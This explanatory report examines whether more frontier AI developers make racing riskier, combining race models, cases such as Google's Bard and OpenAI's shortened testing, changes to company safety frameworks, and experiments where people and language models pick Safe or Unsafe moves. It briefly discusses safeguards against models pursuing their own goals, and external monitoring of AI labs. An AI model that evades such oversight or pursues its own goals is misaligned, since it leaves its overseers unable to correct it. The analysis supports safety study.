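Two developers are the worst case for any π up to 1, including π = 0.1. At π = 5, a third developer makes the race more dangerous, a fourth makes no difference, and the pressure doesn't fall back to its two-developer level until there are seven. In general, the pressure is highest when the number of developers, N, is close to 1 + √(1 + π). A lone developer is under no pressure because it has nobody to beat, so in this model the first rival always does harm and only later ones can help.

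Extra rivals help because they make a slight increase in recklessness less likely to win a developer the prize, while the expected loss from that increase hardly changes. This is because a developer that crosses the threshold loses everything, no matter how many others do too. In the Oxford model, by contrast, adding rivals reduces the expected loss as fast as it reduces the developer's chance of winning.

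Polborn considers π ≤ 1 a mild assumption, because almost anyone would refuse the coin toss. That is plausible for people who would die in the catastrophe, but a company that counts only its own money may accept the toss. In Gan's model, developers lose a stake B in a catastrophe and can win a prize Π of 3B, which in Polborn's terms is a π of 3. At that value, three developers are the worst case. Whether a third frontier developer calms the race therefore depends partly on whether its rivals' executives base their decisions on the risk to their own lives or on their company's share price.

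The result also applies only to the best equilibrium. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, since a developer protects nobody by keeping its restrictions when its rivals have dropped all of theirs. Polborn expects the better outcome because it is the natural one to coordinate on and the only one left if developers move one after another. If α is high enough, however, complete recklessness is the only equilibrium, and an additional developer neither helps nor hurts.

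An entrant's preferences affect the risk only if its π is higher than that of every existing developer. The developer with the highest π determines how reckless all of them are, because it is the first to break any more careful arrangement. Suppose that two developers with π = 0.1 face a catastrophe risk of 6.7 percent, as in the table. If a third enters with π = 0.5, the risk rises to 22 percent. If the entrant instead has π = 0.01, it fears catastrophe ten times as much as its rivals but ends up copying them, and the risk falls to 6.1 percent, the same as if its π were 0.1.

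### When each developer adds its own danger

In Gan's variant with a fixed hazard for each developer, the part of the hurdle that comes from the contest is

3κ × (N − 1)π / (N(N + π))

if π again stands for Π/B. (The 3 is there because he scales each developer's hazard to an industry of three.) This is Polborn's fraction, which is why the pressure peaks at three developers when Π = 3B.

Interpolating between the values Gan reports suggests that capability research takes up roughly 34 percent of each developer's computing power with two developers, 50 percent with three, 44 percent with four and 34 percent with five. The corresponding probabilities of catastrophe are about 56, 75, 83 and 87 percent. Because pressure falls beyond three developers, each developer is about as careful in a field of five as in a field of two, but the industry is far more dangerous because it has five sources of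 danger instead of two. Gan does not claim, however, that total risk must always rise with the number of developers.

The two models differ in whether all developers share the same risk or each adds a separate one. If AI is dangerous because everybody trains it by the same flawed method, a second system of equal strength may reveal nothing that the first would not have, and Polborn's assumption is reasonable. If catastrophes come from blunders that one company makes and another avoids, each new company adds another chance of a blunder. Real risks are probably a mixture, and how many developers are too many depends on the share that comes from independent blunders.

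### Deploying too early, or waiting for the other

Similarity between systems is also central to the model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026). To show the effect of adding a second developer, they compare when a single developer releases an AI that may be unsafe with when two developers do.

The model has two periods, and an AI is unsafe with probability λ. A safe AI earns its developer 1 in each period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its developer a liability of L. A developer that deploys in the first period learns whether its AI is safe and can withdraw an unsafe one before the second. A developer that waits can test its AI privately. The test detects an unsafe AI with probability β and never flags a safe one. If only one of two developers deploys in the first period and its AI is safe, it keeps a share k of the market, more than half,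 when the other enters. The similarity of the two AIs, ρ, ranges from 0, where their safety is independent, to 1, where both are safe or both are unsafe.

The next table uses invented inputs, with payoffs calculated from the model's formulas. In both cases the systems are perfectly similar, L is 1, and the two periods count equally. In the first case, λ is 55 percent, tests are perfect, and an early deployer keeps 80 percent of the market. In the second, λ is 58 percent, tests catch 70 percent of unsafe systems, and an early deployer keeps 51 percent of the market.

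| Expected payoff | Perfect tests, large head start | Weaker tests, small head start |
|---|---|---|
| Lone developer deploys early | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Lone developer waits | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Two developers, both deploy early | 0.175 each | 0.13 each |
| Two developers, both wait | 0.225 each | 0.06 each |
| One deploys early, the other waits | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.05 and 0.21 |

A lone developer waits in the first case, because it learns everything from the test that it would learn from deployment. With two developers, each earns more by deploying early whatever the other does. It earns 0.26 instead of 0.225 if the other waits, and 0.175 instead of 0.09 if the other deploys early. Both therefore deploy early, and both earn less than if they had both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

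The second case is the reverse. A lone developer deploys early because its test is too weak to be worth the delay. If a second developer is added, both wait, each hoping that the other will go first and show whether this kind of AI is safe. Both would earn more by deploying early, but the public may be better off with the delay. Choi and colleagues show that if a catastrophe would harm society enough, and the second period does not count for much more than the first, both developers should wait.

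With these weaker tests and small head start, a second developer causes a delay only if λ is between about 57.6 and 58.8 percent. A second developer does no harm over a wider range, from about 50.5 to 57.6 percent. In that range, one developer deploys early, as it would have done alone, and the other deploys only if the first system turns out to be safe.

First-mover advantage is what turns waiting into rushing. When tests are perfect and both periods count equally, the gain from getting in ahead of the other developer is

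(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)

and early deployment costs λL − (1 − λ) on average in the first period. If the gain is larger than the cost, both deploy early. If it is less than half the cost, both wait. In between, either can happen, and a developer may rush only because it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the fear of missing out. In the first case of the table the gain is 0.135 and the cost 0.10. Had the early deployer kept only 60 percent of the market, the gain would have been 0.045, and both would have waited.

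Similarity between the two systems can encourage developers to rush or to wait. A head start is valuable only if both systems prove safe, because otherwise there is no rival to be ahead of in the second period. Similar systems are more likely to both be safe, which makes rushing more attractive. If the two systems in the first case were unrelated, the gain would fall from 0.135 to 0.061, and rushing would no longer be certain. But similarity also lets one developer learn from the other's deployment, which is why both wait in the second case. When tests are good, learning from a rival is worth little, so similarity mainly encourages racing.

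A newcomer that starts from another developer's open-weight model, or trains on its answers, is likely to be similar to existing projects. A newcomer with its own method is less likely to be similar, so according to this account it would do less to start a race where tests are good. For the same reason, Choi and colleagues favour giving academic researchers more computing power and data, and supporting open-weight models, which reduce the advantage of being first.

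The model covers only two developers, and it assumes that a catastrophe ends when the developer withdraws its AI. This assumption fits harms such as dangerous medical advice or exposing banks to attack. But if a rival's AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to learn from it. For the worst dangers, the benefit of letting someone else go first therefore disappears, while any developer that thinks it will survive still has a reason to rush.

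### A careful entrant

Founders who promise to be more careful than their competitors usually hope the competitors will follow, and the fixed-pool model offers some support for this. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed could influence private developers in a similar way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues limit both conclusions to "some environments".

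In the earlier invented example, two developers each spend 20 percent of their resources on speed, and the risk of doom is 20 percent. Suppose one of them commits to spending only 10 percent. Its rival can then stay ahead with less, so the rival's best choice falls to about 13.5 percent, and the risk of doom drops to about 12 percent. The careful developer now wins only 35 percent of the time, but its expected payoff rises from −0.20 to −0.05 because it is less likely to die in a catastrophe caused by its rival. The rival's expected payoff is higher, at 0.19.

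The commitment has to be credible because the first developer has an incentive to break it. Once the rival has slowed to 13.5 percent, the first developer would do best by going back up to about 16 percent. If the rival expects that, it won't slow down. The first developer would have to limit its own ability to speed up, for instance by giving someone outside the company the power to stop a training run, because a public statement of values does not solve this problem.

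Adding a careful developer reduces risk less than making an existing one careful. Suppose a public project enters the two-developer example as a third developer of equal size and spends 10 percent of its resources on speed. The two private developers each still spend about 20 percent, and the risk of doom falls only from 20 to 19 percent. An ordinary third company would instead have raised the risk to 25 percent. If the public project spent more than about 14 percent on speed, the risk would be higher than with no third developer.

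The effect on speed spending depends on where the public project's money comes from. If the industry has $100 billion, the two private developers spend $20 billion on speed. If the public project takes a third of that money, total spending on speed falls to about $17 billion. If it brings $50 billion of its own instead, the total rises to about $25 billion, even though it spends only $5 billion on speed itself. A cautious project that takes researchers and chips from the leaders slows the industry down, while one for which a government builds new factories and data centres may speed it up.

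Gan is less optimistic about setting an example. He starts with three developers that each put half of their computing power into capability research, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, and has one of them slow down on its own:

| Share for capability research at the restrained developer | Rivals' share | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if all three kept to the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
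| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one developer almost stops, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets 27 percent of the benefit of a common rule. Most of that comes from the restrained developer itself. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61 percent, because a third of the hazard had nearly vanished. The rivals' slowing lowers it by only another four percentage points. An entrant has no earlier hazard to remove, so it can bring about only the smaller part of the benefit, which comes from rivals slowing down.

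In his model, one developer's restraint can make its rivals either slow down or speed up. When one developer holds back, each of the others becomes more likely to win the prize, and this has two effects. A developer with better odds already expects to receive more, so an extra month's lead adds proportionally less. But a lead is also most useful when the odds are near even, because the contest is then closest. For a small act of restraint, the first effect is stronger, and rivals slow down, only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the stake B, where N is the number of developers. With two developers, any prize meets this condition, but the prize must exceed 3B with three developers and 8B with four. With four developers and a prize of 3B, a little restraint by one would therefore make the others speed up, provided they had spare computing power.

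The more developers there are, the less any one of them can achieve by behaving well. This is another drawback of entering the field, and careful founders have reason to notice it.

### Open findings and known rivals

In one version of Gan's model, the number of developers does not matter. Every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, so all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead in a contest for the prize. Each developer's research also advances all the others, so no developer can gain time for itself while leaving most of the added danger to the rest. The hurdle for another month of delay therefore falls to r, however large the prize is, and the developers choose the same slow pace as under a common rule.

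Openness does not necessarily speed everyone up. It makes each finding more useful but less profitable, so a company has little reason to spend billions on a discovery that its competitors will get immediately.

Gan presents complete publication as a benchmark and lists three ways real releases fall short of it. A delayed release gives the publisher a head start, and each month of delay multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about 1.08. Developers keep some of their research secret, which again gives them a private reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out. The catastrophe in his model is a loss of control over AI, so he does not count the harm that criminals or hostile states could do with published research.

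A single open newcomer among secretive leaders shares its findings without receiving theirs, so the leaders keep competing with one another, now with some help from the newcomer. Meta's open-weight models and most Chinese ones are closer to this case than to Gan's benchmark, because outsiders can see how the finished models behave but not everything their developers learned while building them.

Publishing findings is different from revealing one's strength to rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues model states racing for a dangerous military technology. In their model, revealing strength makes rivals race less hard when one is far ahead, but makes them cut back on safety when they are close.

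The effect of an entrant announcing its results therefore depends on what the results are. If an entrant close behind the leader kept its strength secret, the leader might stay careful for a while, but it might also grow nervous about not knowing how strong the entrant was.

Secrecy about capabilities also makes it harder for developers to sustain a joint slowdown, according to Gan's summary of Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model. A newcomer that opens its work to outside evaluators would help most in that situation, because the other developers need to know whether it is safe to hold back.

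### Assumptions that change the answer

The same entrant can be harmful under one assumption and helpful under another. For instance, a careful company that catches up with the leader narrows the leader's margin, but its caution may also persuade the leader to slow down.

| Assumption | An added developer tends to do harm if | It tends to do no harm, or to help, if |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | It brings new money and chips, so the industry spends more on speed | It is cautious and takes resources from faster rivals |
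| Value of the prize | Developers value winning more than they fear a catastrophe | They fear a catastrophe at least as much, there are already two of them, and one threshold applies to all (Polborn) |
| Head start | The first to deploy keeps most of the market | Being first is worth little, and developers can learn from one another's deployments (Choi and colleagues) |
| Shared risk | Each developer is a separate source of danger (Gan) | All face the same danger, and the most reckless one sets it |
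| Entrant's caution | It is more reckless than everyone else | It credibly commits itself to going slowly, and its rivals respond |
| Distance from the lead | It is just behind or just ahead of the leader, and everyone knows it | It is far behind, or so far ahead that nobody can catch it by cutting safety |
| Findings | Developers keep them secret | Every developer publishes them at once |

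## How developers respond to new rivals, in practice and in experiments

In the models, the effect of one more developer depends largely on how the others react. Real developers have reacted to newcomers by bringing releases forward, as Google did after ChatGPT, and by adopting a newcomer's safety practices, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear to have done with Anthropic's. The dates of these reactions are certain, but it is an inference that the newcomers caused them, and the evidence for that is much stronger in some cases than in others.

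### Google after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but had not opened it to the general public. CNBC reported that two weeks after the launch, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Jeff Dean, who then ran its AI research, told staff that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up if its chatbot made things up. Before the end of the year, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. An early advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

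That April, Bloomberg reported that an employee who tried Bard before its release had called it a "pathological liar", and that a manager responsible for reviewing AI risks had overruled colleagues who thought it was not ready.

The evidence that ChatGPT hastened Google's release of Bard is strong. Google had much the same technology and the same worries in November as in February, and the main change was that a rival's chatbot had become hugely popular. Microsoft, OpenAI's backer, was also adding chat to its search engine, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made [Google] dance". But Google would presumably have released a chatbot eventually, so ChatGPT only brought Bard forward by an unknown number of months. Google was also reacting to a product that threatened its main source of income, rather than to OpenAI's founding seven years earlier.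 A newcomer without such a product might have provoked little more than a bidding war for staff.

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. When it too began releasing its model, in March 2023, it explained that the gap between Claude and what the public already had was now smaller. On this reasoning, a release does little harm once a rival has put out something similar. That is plausible for any one company, but if every developer follows it, the most impatient one determines when the others start releasing.

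### American developers after DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. On many tests it did about as well as OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model of that kind, and it cost users far less. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "legit invigorating" to have a new competitor and that the company would "pull up some releases".

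OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January. Altman had announced in December that it would come out around the end of January, so the timing doesn't clearly show a response to R1. OpenAI and its partners also announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1 appeared, which was much too soon for it to be a reaction. A smaller change is easier to attribute to R1. In early February OpenAI began to show users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as R1 did, and Altman credited R1 with changing OpenAI's mind.

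His promise to bring releases forward is direct evidence that he meant to go faster, though he also had a commercial reason to sound unworried that week. Outsiders cannot tell which releases moved, or by how much, without OpenAI's internal schedule.

Amodei responded differently, with an essay urging the United States to tighten its export controls on chips. A leader that does this is trying to slow the newcomer instead of outrunning it, and the race models don't include that response.

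### Less time for tests

The most direct reports of reduced safety work concern OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing, reported that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate new models, compared with months in the past. Someone who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months, and said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

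A few days later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave a technical reason for the change. Advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep pace. The company said experts would still carry out "deep dives" as well. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report from the same day, emphasized faster product development.

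Both explanations may be partly right. A developer that tests twelve models for two weeks each spends about as much time testing as one that tests a single model for six months. If each of the twelve differs only slightly from the one before, the shorter tests miss little. But two-week tests will miss a capability that takes two months to find. Developers may be releasing models more often because of competition, which makes it hard to say how much of the drop in testing time per model is due to rivals, let alone to any one newcomer.

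### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers include possible responses to rivals in their safety frameworks, the published rules for testing models and holding them back. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

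*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found similar provisions elsewhere. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if competitors had no equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Meta's threshold applies only to a model that "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". If a newcomer's model already makes an attack possible, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely, and the threshold doesn't apply to it for that attack.

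The reasoning is sound for one company at a time. Suppose a criminal can choose among four models, and only a newcomer's lacks safeguards. The criminal will use that one, so any one of the other three developers could drop its safeguards with hardly any effect. But if all three do so and the newcomer later adds safeguards, the criminal still has three unprotected models to choose from. According to the same study, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends such clauses on the grounds that fixed thresholds put a careful developer at a disadvantage when its competitors continue to use weaker safeguards.

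In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after its Astra model came close to the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, but still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing. OpenAI accepted this while competing closely with Anthropic and Google, so a tight race does not always prevent a developer from adopting safeguards that require more computing.

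By contrast, Anthropic's current promises about rivals cover when it will be more careful. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists three such situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or that plausibly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What a new developer can change |
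|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, while its lead lasts | One that is close behind ends the promise |
| All competitors with such models can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does | One that cannot show them releases Anthropic |
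| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay | One with a better safeguard triggers the promise |

The second promise is less likely to bind Anthropic as the number of competitors grows. If, for illustration, each competitor had an independent 80 percent chance of proving that its measures are strong, the promise would bind Anthropic with a probability of 64 percent (0.8²) with two competitors and 41 percent (0.8⁴) with four. The first promise has little force while OpenAI's best public model scores about as high as Anthropic's. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

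### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also spread caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a careful company that publishes safety techniques others can adopt, informs the public about the risks, and attracts talented people by behaving responsibly. When somebody joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

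Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. His evidence about hiring is his own recollection, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

The best test is the spread of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, made if-then commitments, such as introducing stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to help make dangerous weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, which Anthropic (2026) counts as a success for its policy. The timing fits this claim, but governments were also pushing developers in that direction.

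| Date | Event | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy | An outside group, now called METR, was promoting the idea |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Britain had asked developers for safety policies before its November summit |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | The Seoul summit began four days later |
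| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies, including xAI and China's Zhipu, promise in Seoul to publish frameworks | Britain and South Korea organised the agreement |
| February 2025 | Meta, xAI and others publish theirs | The Seoul deadline fell that month |
| November 2026 | OpenAI brings in embedded outside assessors | The White House had urged similar steps |

In Seoul, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, most with the if-then structure that Anthropic had been the first to adopt. Government pressure alone does not easily explain this similarity, since officials had not prescribed the structure in such detail. Another company might have gone first with METR's help, but once Anthropic had published such a policy, it was difficult for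 the others to call the idea impractical.

The last row of the table is the most recent possible case of copying. Earlier in the autumn, Amodei had committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin similar work there. This came within weeks of Anthropic's commitment, but a White House accord had meanwhile recommended comparable measures to the whole industry, so the influence of Anthropic's example is hard to separate from that of the government's advice.

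California, New York and the European Union now require developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and OpenAI has published a separate governance framework explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules. A new developer that publishes a framework today may therefore simply be obeying the law. Anthropic believes the earlier voluntary policies made these laws easier to write. If so, that may be the most lasting effect of its example, because the laws also bind companies that would not have chosen to follow it.

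### What the newcomers copied

AI companies have apparently converged on a similar format for their safety frameworks, but none of the frameworks is very strong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies left themselves discretion over whether to pause, and that some put off deciding on safeguards until dangerous capabilities appeared. A company that combined the best existing practice from all the frameworks would still score only 40 percent on the study's criteria for safeguards against misuse.

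The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades the companies' broader safety work. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D on plans for keeping control of AI that is more capable than people.

These grades are a year old and reflect the institute's own view of what matters, but they don't support the idea that newcomers are generally more careful or less careful than established developers. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had the highest score, while xAI and DeepSeek, both founded in 2023, were near the bottom with Meta, a much older company. The grades also fit poorly with Amodei's account of hiring. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete with Anthropic for researchers and scored close to it, as he would predict,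 but Meta and xAI compete for the same researchers and scored far below it. The index did not grade the newest American companies, such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab.

In November 2026 the same institute condemned Anthropic in a statement for a "reckless race" towards self-improving AI, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report. The two judgements are compatible, because a company can be more careful than its competitors and still be doing something that the institute thinks nobody should do.

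### How Anthropic's own policy changed

As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the clearest promise in Anthropic's 2023 policy was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic then loosened the policy in stages. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed ASL-3, its security standard for dangerous models, to exclude sophisticated insiders, and later that month it applied the standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from the many users who might get around its safeguards.

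Critics doubted that voluntary rules would last. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quoted a senior safety researcher at a leading developer, who expected such rules to work only for a time. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) presented Claude Opus 4, the first model under the new standard, as evidence that voluntary governance is fragile.

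In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, more demanding measures that the whole industry ought to take, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore changed its commitments because of what it expected rivals to do, not in response to a particular newcomer.

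Competition was also only one of Anthropic's reasons. The company had found the danger thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the models were safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous either. Longer laboratory trials were inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. The highest levels might also have required protection against the best state-backed hackers, which the research organisation RAND described as "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would have had both problems, though it would have been freer to wait while it worked on them.

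In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, sets public safety goals and grades itself on them, and submits some reports to outside reviewers. Outsiders learn more from these measures than they did from the original policy, but the measures do not prevent a model from being developed or released.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He also conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* drew the opposite lesson from Anthropic's freedom to revise the policy, arguing that a voluntary limit works only as long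 as the developer agrees to it.

Karnofsky's point answers the charge of a broken promise well, but it weakens the case for Anthropic as an entrant. In the models where rivals do slow down for a careful developer, the reason is that the developer cannot easily change course.

OpenAI's safety commitments have also been disputed. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Model Republic reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity. Model Republic argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous and said those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

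The safety measures that have spread are mostly ones companies could afford. Anthropic introduced filters that block answers about biological and chemical weapons, found their cost reasonable, and reports that some other companies now use similar ones. The promise to stop would have cost far more, and Anthropic withdrew it before models reached the dangerous capability levels it was written for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reached a mixed verdict consistent with this record, allowing that a company can be the best available alternative and still not be good enough.

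A recent pause at Anthropic may show whether behaviour that requires more sacrifice can spread as well. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Two days later, the latest entry on Anthropic's list of policy versions was still July's, so the pause did not come with a new version. The pause will give Amodei his best example yet if OpenAI and Google also hold back, but it will give the critics theirs if those companies use the time to win Anthropic's customers. Anthropic can still train models and use them internally during the pause, so even rivals that copied it might not slow down much.

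### A model of safe and unsafe developers

Nobody can observe how companies would have behaved in 2023 without ChatGPT, but experimenters can run a much simpler race many times. Two recent experiments use a game that goes back to *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In that paper's model, a developer works either safely, at speed 1, or unsafely, at a higher speed s. With probability p, an unsafe developer suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained.

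Suppose the prize for finishing first is far larger than anything developers earn on the way. If all of them work unsafely, the prize arrives s times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. They are better off if everyone works safely when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s

But a developer that works unsafely against a safe rival takes the whole prize. With two developers, the unsafe one gets all of it against a safe rival and half against another unsafe one. A safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Adding up the two cases gives 1.5 against 0.5, a ratio of 3. If developers imitate whoever does better, safe work therefore spreads only when

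p > 1 − 1/(3s)

At s = 1.5, the first limit is 33 percent and the second is 78 percent. Between these limits, everyone would gain from safety, but unsafe work takes over. Below 33 percent, unsafe work is also better for the developers as a group, because the speed is worth the risk.

Han and colleagues report that their results hold for more than two developers, the main change being a shift in an upper limit. Repeating the calculation for N developers replaces the 3 with N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). The second limit then rises to 88 percent with three developers, 92 percent with four and 94 percent with five, while the first stays at 33 percent. Each added developer widens the range of risk in which unsafe work wins although nobody benefits, but adds less harm than the one before. When the risk is below 33 percent or close to 100, one more developer makes no difference.

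### Two people in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a two-player version online. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round, knowing what the other had chosen in the previous round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 to Safe's 1 against a Safe rival and 2 to Safe's 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

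The winner then faced a possible setback that wiped out all its points. The probability was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For a race of exactly nine rounds, the rules give these expected points:

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
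| Both always Unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |
| One always Unsafe, the other always Safe | 109 and 5 | 49 and 5 | 12 and 5 |
| One Unsafe in a single round, the other always Safe | 109 and 9 | 103 and 9 | 99 and 9 |

The last row shows why mutual restraint is hard to keep up. A single Unsafe move wins the whole prize if the rival never responds, and even at the highest setting the move carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback. A rival that wants to stay in the race has to make an Unsafe move too.

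Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and 340 finished. They had registered two predictions in advance, but the results supported neither. Players were no more careful with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, and people who liked gambles in a separate task did not choose Unsafe more often. In a group added later, with a maximum of 10 percent, players chose Unsafe somewhat more often than in the other two. One caption in the paper reverses this result, but the regression estimates and the discussion are consistent with it. In the first five rounds, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time overall.

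The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. In an analysis without interactions between the predictors, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70 percent of the time. When the analysis allowed each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, the link shrank by more than half and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

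The evidence is weaker that falling behind, which gives the paper its title, makes players choose Unsafe more often. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both had just played Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Without the interaction terms, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The rules also encourage players who are sure to lose to choose Unsafe, because only a winner or joint winner can suffer a setback. These players earn more from Unsafe in every round and risk nothing, whereas a real company in last place can still cause an accident and suffer for it.

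The experiment's main limitation on the question of entry is that every race had two players, so it cannot show the effect of adding a rival, even the effect of going from one company to two. It does offer some support for one step in the argument, that one company's haste can lead another to hurry. The risk in the game was also private, whereas the race models assume a shared catastrophe. Players were often careless even though they would bear all of the harm themselves.

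### More companies, and AI players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Han and Fernández Domingos, 2026) extended the game to as many as five companies and had language models play it. In races with two companies, the differences between models were far larger than the differences between people's averages at different risk levels. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 17 percent of the first five rounds, Claude Opus 5 in 33 percent, GPT-5.4-nano in 54 percent, and three Gemini models in 73 to 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano nearly matched the human average, but its play was less varied than that of people, who showed every pattern that Pham and colleagues identified.

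For larger groups, they ran 180 races with two of OpenAI's small models:

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

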